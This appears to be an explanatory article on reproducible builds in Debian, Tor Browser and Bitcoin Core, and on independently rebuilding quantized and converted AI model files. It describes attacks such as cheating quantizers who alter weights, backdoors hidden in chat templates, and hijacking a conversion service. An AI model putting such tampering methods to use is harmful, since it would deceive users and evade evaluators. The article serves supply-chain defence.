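# Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding of converted and quantized AI models

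## What an independent rebuild proves about a program or a model file

A reproducible build is a software build that outsiders can repeat from the source code to get the same program, byte for byte. The Linux distribution Debian, the anonymity network Tor and the payment software Bitcoin Core use reproducible builds so that people who had no part in making a program can check where it came from. AI models also have a gap between what experts inspect and what users run. A developer trains a model, saves its numbers in a file called a checkpoint, and evaluates that checkpoint. Somebody then converts the checkpoint to another file format, merges it with other models, or quantizes it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The output of that step, called the shipped file, is what people run.

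The person who converts a model may have no connection to its developer. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 327 model files, nearly all of them quantized and most of them from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally. Registry operators or volunteers make such files, and neither the download pages nor the file metadata that Patodiya examined recorded any test that the files work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe the same split within industry, where the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that puts it into production. They add that nothing on public model hubs indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended in training. An insider at the developer or an outside quantizer could therefore change a model after its evaluation, and the published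 test results would apply to the original checkpoint but not necessarily to the version people use.

### Source code, binaries and hashes

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs, which few people can understand by looking at them. Most users download only the binary. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) point out in *Reproducible Builds* that even careful review of the source then gives no assurance about the program, because someone can alter it during compilation or distribution, for example by compromising a build server or coercing an engineer into adding a vulnerability. The Reproducible Builds project, the non-profit that popularized the practice, adds that a change to the binary alone is essentially invisible even to the program's authors.

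This happened to the software company SolarWinds in an attack that became public in December 2020. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, malware on a build machine watched for the compilation of Orion, the company's network management product, and swapped in an altered source file while the compiler was working. The compiled program file contained the malicious code and carried the company's digital signature, probably because the code was inserted before the signing step, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*. If the build had been reproducible, a second build from the developers' source, on a machine the attackers did not control, would have produced a visibly different file.

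Two people can check for such a difference without bringing their copies together, by each computing a hash of their own copy and comparing the results. A hash is a short fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters, that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file of any length. According to Barker's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, an older edition of the US government standard for these functions, any change to the input will very probably change the hash. If the hashes match, the files are, for practical purposes, bit-for-bit identical.

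Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if, given the same source, build environment and instructions, "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". Artifacts are the main outputs, such as executables, and usually exclude logs. The software's authors or distributors define which features of the environment must match, typically dependency versions and configuration flags, although Reproducible Builds prefers a short list. Lamb and Zacchiroli's definition is stricter about the environment because it requires every build from the agreed source and build dependencies to give identical output wherever it runs.

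The difference between the two wordings matters for models, though it may look pedantic for ordinary programs. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) ran a widely used quantizer that produced the same bytes on every run on one machine but different bytes on another. Such a tool meets the project's definition only if the publisher specifies the processor and compiler as part of the environment.

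### The five inputs to a shipped file

The terms carry over to models fairly directly. The checkpoint corresponds to the source code, the conversion tool to the compiler, and the shipped file to the binary. Rebuilding means repeating the conversion from its stated inputs and comparing the result with the published file. A rebuilder is an independent person or server that does this.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because people can read source code, but nobody can yet read a checkpoint's billions of numbers and work out everything the model will do. Trust in a checkpoint therefore rests mostly on tests. A rebuild links the shipped file to a checkpoint that people tested, but if that checkpoint is malicious, an honest rebuild will reproduce its malicious behavior.

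Those numbers are the model's weights. Training sets them, and the file groups them into large grids called tensors. Precision is how finely the file records each weight, which depends on the number of bits. File size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight, so a model with eight billion weights at four bytes (32 bits) each needs about 32 GB. The *quantize* guide for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, lists one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 32.1 GB. In a common 4-bit format, which in practice averages about 4.9 bits per weight, the same model takes 4.9 GB. llama.cpp's file format is GGUF, and Ollama is built on llama.cpp.

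Quantization is a kind of rounding. In a simple scheme, the tool takes a small block of weights, chooses a scale for the block, and stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, that gives roughly the original value when multiplied by the scale. With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.12 and −0.31 become the codes 2 and −6, which turn back into 0.10 and −0.30 when the model runs. Because the original weights can't be recovered from the codes, anyone checking a quantized file against its checkpoint has to quantize the checkpoint again and compare the two quantized files.

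To do that, a rebuilder needs everything that affects the output. Liu and Tsai write the shipped file as a function of five inputs, Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where T is the transformation and Q is the file that comes out:

- W is the set of full-precision weights that the quantizer reads. For GGUF there are usually two steps, because a script first converts the developer's checkpoint to GGUF and the quantizer then shrinks the result. A rebuilder can repeat each step separately.
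- θ is the quantization recipe, the list saying which number format each tensor gets. One file can mix several formats. llama.cpp's quantizer also has options that keep chosen tensors at other precisions or delete whole layers, so a note saying "quantized with llama.cpp" tells a rebuilder rather little.
- C is the calibration input. In llama.cpp this is an importance matrix, a set of statistics from running the model on sample text, which the quantizer uses to decide where rounding errors matter most. It is optional, though the guide highly recommends it, and it is itself the output of an earlier computation.
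- M covers the parts that are not weights: the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model works on, the chat template, which lays out a conversation before the model reads it, and the metadata. Liu and Tsai cite published attacks that put a backdoor in the chat template and leave every weight alone.
- E is the build environment, meaning the tool version, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

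A change to the weights or recipe should change the file, but a change to the environment, such as a different compiler, ideally would not, since the user has asked for the same model in the same format.

### Why a signature is not enough

The usual protection for a download is a digital signature. The publisher hashes the file and signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, recommends this for models. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a valid signature guarantees that nobody tampered with the files between signing and checking. It does not protect against earlier changes. CoSAI warns that a malicious or compromised insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so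 it wants producers to sign as early as possible.

Early signing helps with the checkpoint, but the developer's signature does not cover a quantized file, whose bytes are all different. CoSAI says that whoever quantizes the model must generate a new signature. Liu and Tsai object that the new signer may be dishonest. They describe a "cheating quantizer" who starts from a sound checkpoint, alters the model, and publishes the result as a plain quantization. This converter can still produce a valid signature for the altered file, because a signature proves who published a file but not that it is faithful to the checkpoint. The converter is usually not the party that signed the checkpoint, so no signature links the quantized file to it.

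A signer can also state how a model was made. CoSAI describes signed claims of the form "this model came from this process with these inputs", and suggests that users can stop trusting a signer whose claim turns out to be false. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain how anyone would discover that a claim was false.

A rebuild can check a conversion without relying on the converter's honesty. The rebuilder downloads the checkpoint, checks its hash against the developer's signature, runs the stated conversion with the stated recipe, calibration statistics and environment, and hashes the output. If honest conversion can yield only one result, any departure from it, even a single altered code in a single block, gives a different hash, and Liu and Tsai note that one honest rebuilder is enough to detect it. When rebuilders disagree, users still have to decide which hash to trust. Lamb and Zacchiroli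 suggest that it may be the one that more than half of the builders report, which works only as long as attackers control fewer than half of them.

Repeating the evaluation on the shipped file is worth doing, but it does not replace a rebuild, because a dishonest converter can leave the answers to the test questions intact and change the model's behaviour elsewhere. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which evaluators that saw only outputs accepted most of the altered deployments, while a comparison of hashes caught every change to a listed component.

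### Why conversion is easier to rebuild than training

Recreating a large model's checkpoint from its training data is rarely realistic for an independent rebuilder. Training occupies many processors for a long time and costs far more than most outsiders could afford, and developers often do not publish the data. Small differences in rounding or in the order of operations can also build up over a long run, so two honest runs may end with different weights.

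Conversion is a much better candidate for independent rebuilding. Its main input is a single finished checkpoint, and anyone who has the file can compute its hash. The work is short and needs no special hardware. llama.cpp quantizes on an ordinary processor, and Liu and Tsai ran their experiments, on models of up to 14 billion weights, on one Apple M4 machine and one workstation. Calibration is a partial exception, because producing an importance matrix requires running the model over a body of text. That is a larger computation, with more opportunities for numerical differences, but a rebuilder can avoid it if the converter publishes the matrix.

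Starting from the checkpoint also fits the purpose of a rebuild. The developer evaluated the checkpoint, however it was produced, and the rebuild is meant to check what happened to it afterwards.

### What a rebuilder has to settle

How well this check works for models depends on whether anyone can repeat the conversion exactly, whether an outsider can obtain the inputs, and what a match shows.

Exact repetition matters because the method works by comparing hashes. If two honest rebuilders with different compilers get different bytes, there is no single correct hash to compare against. A mismatch then no longer shows that anyone tampered with the file, since it could simply result from one of them using a different kind of computer.

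Whether outsiders can obtain the inputs depends partly on what the converter discloses. A converter who keeps full private records may be able to recreate a file that outsiders cannot. Such a file is reproducible, but it is verifiable only if an outsider can also recover the needed inputs from what the converter published. Liu and Tsai make the same distinction, and count a file as unverifiable until its maker has disclosed enough, even if rebuilding it is possible in principle.

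A match shows that the stated process, applied to the stated inputs, produces the published file. This can be very useful. Six of the Ollama files that Patodiya tested solved none of 164 programming tasks. The first version of the study compared five of the six with another distributor's files and judged them to be defective conversions. Patodiya then rebuilt all five from the original checkpoints using the same recipe, and every tensor was identical. The five files were therefore faithful quantizations of the released weights, even though they failed every task.

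## How Debian, Tor and Bitcoin Core let outsiders rebuild their programs

Developers of ordinary software have made independent rebuilds work for more than a decade. Bitcoin Core was the first of the best-known projects to do so, because a tampered copy could steal its users' money. According to Reproducible Builds' *History*, programmers wrote the first versions of a tool called Gitian in 2011 so that Bitcoin users could trust what they downloaded. The Tor Browser followed in 2013, and its success encouraged Debian's developers to attempt the same for an entire operating system.

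### Bitcoin Core: compile first, sign later

Compilers tend to pick up details of the computer they run on, such as its name, the time on its clock and the folder that holds the source code. Gitian removes most of these differences by running the build inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that looks the same to the compiler wherever it runs. According to the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two*, the builder supplies a descriptor that lists the source code to fetch, along with a script to run. Gitian returns the compiled program and the version and hash of every package on the virtual machine.

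Bitcoin Core moved from Gitian to Guix in 2021. Guix is a package manager that builds programs in an isolated environment from exact versions of their tools and libraries. A release now has two building stages with a signing step between them, which Bitcoin Core describes in its public collection of build records:

1. Several people compile the program from the same version of the source code. Each of them lists the hashes of the resulting files in a document called noncodesigned.SHA256SUMS and signs that list with a personal key.
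2. The holders of the project's code-signing keys use the compiled files to make the code signatures for Windows and macOS, and pass these signatures to the builders.
3. Each builder attaches the code signatures to their own copies, hashes the results and signs a second list, all.SHA256SUMS, which covers every program file on the project's website.

The procedure uses two kinds of signature. A code signature is inside the program file, where Windows or macOS looks for it before running the program. A builder's signature is a separate file that the builder uses to vouch for a list of hashes.

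Only the holder of a secret key can make a code signature, and the project can't give that key to outsiders. If it compiled and signed its programs in one step, even an outsider's honest rebuild would not match the released file. Compiling before signing gives the project a file that anyone can reproduce. The project then publishes the code signature as another input, which a rebuilder can attach without having the key.

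In a mailing-list exchange between Koppen, Tuuranton and Yawning Angel, Tuuranton reported that the macOS download of Tor Browser 6.0 had a different hash from the one on Tor's website. Koppen explained that version 6.0 was the first with Apple code signing, while the published hash was for the unsigned file. Users had no instructions yet for removing the signature, so they could not easily tell this harmless difference from an attack. A model converter who put a signature or an upload time inside the shipped file would create the same problem for users.

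The two lists of hashes also fixed practical problems with the earlier tool. *guix* (dongcarl, 2021) introduced them after maintainers complained that the tool sometimes listed files they had only unpacked into the output folder, and that those who kept their keys on a smartcard had to approve a separate signature for every platform. A maintainer can now build on one machine and carry only the lists to another for signing, so the build machine never needs access to the key.

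Bitcoin Core's range of downloads can confuse users. AbelLykens (2025), in *builds*, asked the project to add a short explanation because version 29.1 came in signed, unsigned, debug and "codesigning" variants with no description of them.

### Tor Browser: several builders who must agree

Mike Perry, who developed the Tor Browser's new build system, was mainly worried about governments. In the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One*, Perry predicted malware that would infect the machines developers use to compile popular software, then spread to millions of computers in a single, officially signed update. Perry no longer believed that a project could keep its signing keys safe from such attackers, or that disconnecting a build machine from the internet would keep malware off it, and so thought it better not to depend on any one machine. Anyone can download Tor's source code anonymously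 over the Tor network and rebuild the browser to check the official version. An attacker who doesn't know who is checking can't target those people.

Perry also noticed that an offline build machine may still need data from outside. To optimize their Windows builds, the big browser makers ran a first version of the program, recorded which parts of the code run most, and used this profile in the final compilation. Perry objected that the profile came partly from visits to popular websites and partly from the quirks of one computer, so nobody could repeat it or see what was in it. An importance matrix has much the same role in quantization, and a rebuilder has the same reasons to ask where it came from.

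The work took Perry more than two months of full-time effort. Perry announced in *Gitian-based Deterministic Build System for TBB (Need MacOS Help!)* (2013) that people anywhere could now build the Linux and Windows versions and get exactly the files that the Tor Project released, down to the SHA-256 hash. Gitian took care of the computer's name, the clock, the build folder and the compiler version. Firefox, the browser that Tor modifies, had plenty of other ways to vary, and the Tor Project listed the fixes:

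- Firefox's packaging scripts took files in whatever order the disk happened to list them. The developers sorted the lists, and then also had to fix the language setting, because different languages sort letters differently.
- Gitian's fake clock did not cover fractions of a second, which Firefox wrote into some of its libraries. The developers set those fields to zero.
- To satisfy a US government standard, each build generated a throwaway key and signed the cryptographic libraries with it. The developers removed the signature files from the release.
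- In the Windows version three bytes changed at random, for reasons that nobody could find. The developers simply overwrote them.

Several people then sign the final list of hashes, so that a thief who steals one key can't fake the agreement of the others.

The Tor Project has since replaced Gitian with rbm, which runs each build in a container, a lighter kind of isolated environment. The Tor Project's *Tor Browser Build* describes a single command that builds the browser and puts a release in a folder named "unsigned". The builder can sign the accompanying list of hashes. The release checklist in the Tor Project's *fixup! Bug 40451* lists "Ensure builders have matching builds" before the signing steps. For test versions of the Mullvad Browser, which uses the same build system, the Tor Project asks for builds on at least two of three machines: its own, one belonging to Mullvad, and a developer's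 computer. An attacker would therefore usually have to break into two organizations to get a bad file past this stage.

The developers can also check that a signed file matches the unsigned build. A script in the Tor Project's *richard pushed to branch maint-13.0* strips the code signature from each Windows installer and compares the hash of what remains with the hash of the unsigned build. A similar script for update files, in the Tor Project's *richard pushed to branch main*, skipped macOS because the developers did not yet have a good way to remove code signatures there.

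Few outsiders seem to know they can make these checks. A proposal in the Tor Project's *Document how to verify reproducibility of build of a mullvad/tor browser release* is based on the belief that many users don't know the builds are reproducible. It suggests putting a short text file next to each release. The file would list the source repository and exact version, the build command, the expected hashes and instructions for removing embedded signatures.

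### Debian: rebuilding what the archive distributes

Bitcoin Core and the Tor Browser are single products, so a determined developer can find every difference between builds by hand. But Debian already had more than 21,000 source packages in 2014, most of them written by people who had never heard of reproducible builds. The idea had come up on Debian's mailing lists in 2000 and 2007 and got little response. After a meeting at Debian's conference in July 2013, a developer known as Lunar and some colleagues planned to start with five packages. They soon found that they couldn't get even one to build identically without first changing Debian's packaging tools.

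Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, summarize 422 documented causes of differences in Debian packages as of November 2023. Timestamps are the most common cause, at 30%, while randomness accounts for 17% and build paths for 16%. Debian's remedy for timestamps was to let build tools replace the current time with the date of the latest entry in the package's change log, which depends only on the source. A program called strip-nondeterminism removes leftover timestamps from finished files.

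Build paths were harder to deal with. Compilers write the location of the source code into the debugging information, so a program compiled in one folder differs from the same program compiled in another. Debian's developers first set the compiler to substitute a fixed path, but it also recorded its own options, which included the real path. They then tried correcting the paths after compilation, but a table inside the file still ended up in a different order. Eventually they gave up and decided that everyone should build in the same folder.

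A rebuilder has to know which folder that was, along with other details of the build, so Debian publishes a .buildinfo file with the packages it builds. The file records the version of every package the build used and has a field for the build path. When two results still differ, developers can use diffoscope, which Lunar wrote under the name debbindiff, to help find out why. It converts many binary formats into readable text and shows the differences side by side, so a developer can see, for example, that two archives contain different dates.

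A volunteer's first large rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of 5,240 source packages, and a second in January 2014 reproduced 67% of 6,887. The second run handled build paths differently and used a deterministic setting in one of the basic tools, so part of the increase came from a change in the test. By November 2014, 61.4% of the 21,448 packages under test were reproducible.

These early numbers come from stress tests. The tester builds a package twice, varying things such as the time, the user name, the language and the order of files, and checks whether the output changes. This is a good way to find fragile packages, but the tester never looks at the file that Debian's users download, so neither a pass nor a failure shows whether somebody has tampered with that file.

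Since late 2024 a second service, reproduce.debian.net, has rebuilt the packages that Debian distributes. Levsen (2026) described the steps in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on 9 May 2026. The program rebuilderd takes a package from Debian's archive and passes it to a chain of tools, which use the .buildinfo file to recreate the original build environment, rebuild the package and compare the result bit for bit with the archive's copy. Some Debian developers consider this the easy test, because it tries to repeat the original conditions instead of varying them. Gevers (2026), in *Re*, replied on behalf of the release team that this is the test that matters to users, who want to know whether the files they run are reproducible.

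Debian's release team lists the differences it expects between its own build machines and those of rebuilders, including the clock, kernel version, file order, amount of memory and processor model. Debian compiles separately for each processor family, such as amd64 for ordinary PCs, but it wants every machine within a family to produce the same bytes. Getting the same bytes is harder for people who convert models, because they usually publish one file for everybody, and rebuilders may have any type of processor.

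Levsen's figures for amd64 were as follows. A suite is one of the collections into which Debian sorts its packages.

| Suite | Contents | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstable | newest uploads | 97.6% | 469 |
| forky | the next release, in preparation | 97.2% | 512 |
| trixie | Debian 13, released in August 2025 | 95.6% | 803 |
| trixie-backports | newer versions for Debian 13 | 83.5% | 32 |
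| trixie-security | security fixes for Debian 13 | 82.7% | 15 |

The suite for security fixes has the lowest rate, which is unfortunate because people install those packages in a hurry. The suite is very small, so a few packages can change the percentage a lot. Results also vary by processor. In forky, Levsen reported 91.1% for ppc64el and 91.6% for riscv64. Users can check their own systems with debian-repro-status, which listed 60 of 2,268 installed packages as not reproducible in Levsen's example.

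Debian also began to enforce reproducibility on the day of the talk. New packages enter unstable first, and software then moves them automatically into testing, the suite that becomes the next release (currently forky). In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that this software now blocks new packages that reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce, as well as updates that make a package already in testing no longer reproducible.

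The rule is less strict than the announcement's statement that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". For now, packages that were already in testing and have never been reproducible can stay, and their failure is not a reason to delay the release. Maintainers can ask for an exception by filing a bug report that explains why they can't fix the problem. The release team can also exempt whole groups of packages, as it does for the small ones that make up Debian's installer, or ignore the results for particular processors. So the rule mostly prevents backsliding. Levsen regards reaching 100% as a political question rather than a technical one, and suggested that duke, the release after forky, could aim for zero unreproducible packages in Debian's main collection.

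### Reproducible is not the same as verifiable

Debian's results depend on having a record of how each package was built. Packages reach testing only if Debian's own machines built them, and those machines produce the .buildinfo file during the build, so a rebuilder can always look up what went in. The package registries for most programming languages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, let authors build packages wherever they like and upload the result, and have no authoritative record of how they were built. Public hubs for AI models work the same way.

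Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that a reproducible build is therefore not enough to verify a package on such registries. An outsider must also recover the package's source version, build environment and instructions, starting with only the published file.

To measure the gap, they sampled 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for the language Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby), taking the newest version of each as of May 2026. Their program looked for each package's source repository and commit (the exact saved state of the source code). It searched signed provenance records and information embedded in the package before guessing, for example by matching the version number to labels in the repository. It then worked out the build tools, ran the registry's standard build command and compared the result with the published file.

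The comparison was more lenient than a comparison of hashes. Solarin and colleagues accepted a rebuild if the bytes were identical, if only the archive's own metadata differed, or if the remaining differences fell on a fixed list of items that do not affect the code, such as generated package descriptions. For packages without provenance records, the results were:

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Matches among finished rebuilds |
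|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% |

On npm, about half the rebuilds finished and about half of those matched, so roughly a quarter of the packages passed both steps. Across all the samples, including packages with provenance records, that share ranged from 25% to 80%.

Random variation in the builds explains little of this. When Solarin and colleagues ran each of their own rebuilds twice, between 93% and 100% of the pairs were byte-for-byte identical, depending on the registry. Outsiders often couldn't find out how the publisher had built the original. In a close study of 134 packages with differences, 61% of the causes were changed versions of build tools or libraries, files generated by the publisher's automated workflow, or edits the workflow had made to the source. One Python project, for instance,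 built its package with version 3.2.3 of the compiler Cython but did not record the version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different code.

Signed provenance records, which identify the workflow and commit used to build a package, help only a little. Packages that had them did much better, and on npm 72.4% of the rebuilds finished and 73.2% of those matched. But when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using the records, they found that the records accounted for a gain of at most 3.6 percentage points. On RubyGems, using the records made the result slightly worse. Publishers who provide provenance apparently also tend to have tidier builds. Crates.io did well because many of its package files record the commit they came from.

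A patient person could certainly have verified some of the packages that failed, which would have raised the success rate. Including packages with no link to a public source repository would have lowered it, because nobody could have verified those. The sample left them out, and they made up between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

Success rates are much lower when the rebuilt file must be identical to the published one. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) ran two existing rebuild tools, macaron and Google's oss-rebuild, on 10,449 popular PyPI releases, all written purely in Python to avoid the complications of compiled code. Macaron built 68.0% of the releases, but only 15.4% of those it built were identical to the published file. Oss-rebuild built 56.5%, of which only 19.1% were identical. The differences were often trivial. A Python package has one file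 that records the name and version of the tool that built it and another that lists the hashes of the package's other files, so a new version of the build tool changes both.

Dietrich and White point out that a security team that investigated every mismatch at these rates would soon stop paying attention. They wrote a program that ignores differences that can't affect how a package behaves. It accepted 60.2% of the macaron rebuilds and 78.9% of the oss-rebuild ones, counting only cases where they had first confirmed that the source matched. This is an improvement, but it requires some trust in the program's rules. People reviewed those rules by hand, but nobody has proved that an attacker can't hide something in an ignored field. A similar program for model files could not safely ignore the chat template.

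A record can also be wrong. For version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun, the signed attestation named the commit that had started the release workflow. The workflow then updated the version number and published from a later commit. Macaron used the commit in the attestation and so built version 1.5.1 instead. Drexel and colleagues found a related fault in Arch Linux, a distribution that does record its build environments. The build instructions for 16 packages of Certbot, which millions of people use to obtain security certificates for websites, changed their own version number after the build system had chosen a matching library. The record correctly listed one version of the library, while the published instructions specified another. No attack was involved, and nobody noticed the mismatch until an outside rebuilder tried to follow the instructions.

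### Inputs that disappear

A build that outsiders can verify today may not remain verifiable. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*. F-Droid is an Android app store that, like Debian, builds its apps from source itself. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from September 2018 to February 2026 that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible.

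F-Droid keeps no explicit record of the operating system it used for each app, so Nanni and colleagues inferred it from the publication date and set up four old versions of Debian with matching versions of F-Droid's own software. Of the app versions, 83.7% still built, and 94% of those were still identical, which is about 79% of the original set. Older versions did worse. Missing libraries caused 76% of the build failures, and missing source code caused another 10%.

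So once a rebuilder finishes the build, age seems to have little effect on the bytes. But rebuilding depends on inputs stored on other people's servers. Debian therefore runs an archive of every package since 2005, while Arch Linux keeps a few years' worth and sends older packages to the Internet Archive. Drexel and colleagues note that small projects can't afford such an archive. A quantized model has fewer inputs than an Android app, but the checkpoint alone can be tens of gigabytes, and the rebuild also fails if the owner deletes the checkpoint.

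### Objections

Critics can say that none of this would have stopped any publicly known attack on Debian, and the most famous recent case supports them. In 2024 somebody planted a backdoor in a source release of the compression library xz. Debian's machines compiled that release for Debian's development versions, and a faithful rebuild from it would also have contained the backdoor.

However, attackers have targeted builds elsewhere, including at SolarWinds. Dietrich and White mention another case, in which attackers hijacked the automated workflow of ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, and inserted a cryptocurrency miner into the files on PyPI. A rebuild from the project's own source would have had a good chance of exposing the miner. Debian's clean record is also weak evidence, because systematic rebuilding of its distributed packages began only in late 2024, and a successful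 attack on a build machine before then could have gone unnoticed.

A reader of Perry's Tor Project post asked why an attacker would compromise the build when browsers have so many other security holes. The reply was that an exploit has to fit the victim's version, operating system and defences, whereas a compromised build reaches every user through one update. A defence against rare attacks can be worthwhile if a single success would do that much damage.

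A more practical weakness is the shortage of independent rebuilders. Drexel and colleagues argue that reproducible builds are useful only if outsiders continually rebuild the software, and they found that the Reproducible Builds project itself ran most of the few testing services. The situation has improved only a little since. Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and asked the audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. A compromised rebuilder can report a false match, and with so few rebuilders, users have few other results to check it against.

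Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to independent rebuilding. Drexel and colleagues run their Arch Linux verifier on a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory. The largest packages need at least 32 GB, however, and they used two bigger virtual machines to clear the initial backlog. The software checks for new packages every five minutes and publishes a result for each. In November 2023, 75.8% of Arch Linux packages were reproducible. Users still lack an easy way to combine results from several rebuilders, and Levsen lists transparency logs, which would let people compare those results, as future work.

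More rebuilders would not help against a flaw they all share. If every rebuilder uses the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same malicious program, and their hashes will match. Ken Thompson made this threat famous in a 1984 lecture describing a compiler that inserts a backdoor into other programs and into new copies of itself, so that the compiler's source code looks clean.

David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, relies on reproducible builds. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, producing a program that should behave like the suspect one. The checker then uses this program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source, the final output should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. A hidden change in the suspect compiler would go undetected only if the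 second compiler contained a corresponding one.

In the discussion under the post, Perry welcomed the method but doubted that it was enough, because malware elsewhere on the build machine could interfere with a sound compiler. The Tor Project therefore hoped to produce identical files on several Linux distributions and processor types, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them. A separate effort, bootstrappable builds, aims to build the whole set of tools from source code and a starting program small enough for people to inspect.

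The same threat applies to quantizers. If all the rebuilders download the same prebuilt copy of llama.cpp and somebody has tampered with it, they will all produce the same wrong file. They can lower that risk by compiling the quantizer themselves with different compilers, provided the resulting programs still write the same bytes.

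## Repeating format conversion and model merging exactly

Before quantizing a model, people often convert its checkpoint to another file format or merge it with other weights. These steps are easier to repeat exactly than quantization, because the tool doesn't have to search for good settings. It copies a number, rounds it or puts it through a short formula. Copying always gives the same bytes. Rounding loses information, but rebuilders who round the same number by the same rule get the same answer. Their answers can differ when the tool draws random numbers or adds several numbers, since the total may depend on the order of the additions.

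### What a converter copies and what it rounds

Many developers publish their checkpoints as safetensors, a format that stores weights without program code. To convert a checkpoint to GGUF, llama.cpp's converter renames the tensors, writes them in its own order and can split a large model into several files called shards. For some model designs, it also rearranges the rows inside a tensor. These steps don't change the values of the weights, but the hashes of the output files depend on them, so a rebuilder needs the same converter version and shard size.

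The converter also writes metadata, including the model's name, tokenizer and chat template. It reads these from files next to the weights, and it can copy details such as the license from the model card, the page that describes the model. If the developer later edits any of this metadata, a new conversion can have a different hash even though the weights are the same.

The weights themselves change when the converter stores them at a different precision, which is called a cast. The common formats are fp32, which uses 32 bits per weight, and fp16 and bf16, which use 16. fp16 uses more of its bits for the digits of a number, so its values near 1 are about 0.001 apart, compared with about 0.008 in bf16. bf16 uses more of its bits for range and covers roughly the same range as fp32, while fp16 can't store anything above 65,504.

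| Cast | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|
| fp16 or bf16 to fp32 | exact |
| fp32 to bf16 | rounds most weights, keeping 8 significant bits of 24 |
| fp32 to fp16 | rounds most weights, keeping up to 11 significant bits; very large values overflow and tiny ones become zero |
| bf16 to fp16 | exact for sizes from about 0.000008 to 65,280; smaller values may round and larger ones overflow |
| fp16 to bf16 | rounds most weights, keeping 8 significant bits of 11 |

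Even casts that round have only one correct result under the usual rule, which is to round to the nearest representable value. If a number is exactly halfway between two values, it rounds to the one whose last bit is zero.

A rebuilder still has to know which precision the converter used. IBM recommends bf16 for newer models in *gguf*, its public pipeline for converting Granite models, because bf16's wide range makes overflow less likely. If that conversion fails, the pipeline automatically switches to fp16. The settings file alone may therefore give the wrong precision, so the publisher should also record the precision of the converter's output.

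Converting a few model designs requires arithmetic on the weights. For models with Mamba layers, which include several in the Granite 4.0 family, llama.cpp's converter computes an exponential for some of the weights. Different math libraries can produce exponentials that differ in the last bit, so these models are worth testing separately.

### A published conversion, rebuilt bit for bit

Liu and Tsai checked this step on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. A third party had published an fp16 GGUF conversion of the model. Liu and Tsai took Alibaba's safetensors and model card at a fixed revision and converted them twice with llama.cpp b3772, the release the third party had named, on a different machine from the publisher's. Both outputs matched the published file bit for bit.

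They also tried a much newer release of the converter, b10448. It produced the same tensor data but different metadata, so the hash of the whole file no longer matched. A rebuilder could confirm that the weights match by comparing the tensors separately, but would still have to explain the differences in the metadata, which includes the chat template.

This is a good result, but it covers only one repository, with a small model of a common design, so it doesn't establish how often conversions match across model designs, publishers or processor types. Liu and Tsai treat the step as outside the main scope of their study.

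The conversion step needs more testing because, according to Liu and Tsai, the party that quantizes a GGUF model usually makes its own fp16 version first. A rebuilder who downloads that fp16 file and repeats only the quantization has not checked the conversion. A dishonest converter could alter the weights while converting them to fp16, quantize them honestly, and pass. Repeating the conversion as well would detect this, because it checks the fp16 file against the developer's own checkpoint.

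Publishers can make a conversion easier to repeat by using fixed versions of their tools. IBM does this for each model family and cites reproducible builds as one reason. Its documentation lists the versions known to work, which for the Granite 4.2 language models are Transformers 5.8.0 (Hugging Face's library for loading models) and llama.cpp b9850. But the entries for the Granite 3.0 and 3.1 language models are blank, and one safety model has two versions listed for each tool, so a rebuilder may have to try up to four combinations.

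IBM also documents an edit that a rebuilder could easily miss. From version 4.52.1, Transformers wrote the wrong class name into a configuration file when it exported the language part of some vision models, so the pipeline corrects the name before converting. A rebuilder who skipped this step would give the converter a different input.

The tests IBM describes check that a converted model runs and gives sensible answers. One prompts the model to explain why the sky is blue and checks the answer for words such as "Rayleigh" or "scatter". Such tests can catch broken files but, like other evaluations, they can't replace a rebuild. The pipeline already has most of what it would need to repeat a conversion on a second machine and compare hashes.

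### When someone else runs the converter

People who use a hosted conversion service have to trust whoever controls it. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that an attacker could take over a public service that converted older PyTorch files to safetensors on Hugging Face, the largest hub for AI models. The older files could contain code that ran when loaded, and the service loaded whatever its users submitted. A malicious model could therefore leave behind code that altered other people's models during conversion.

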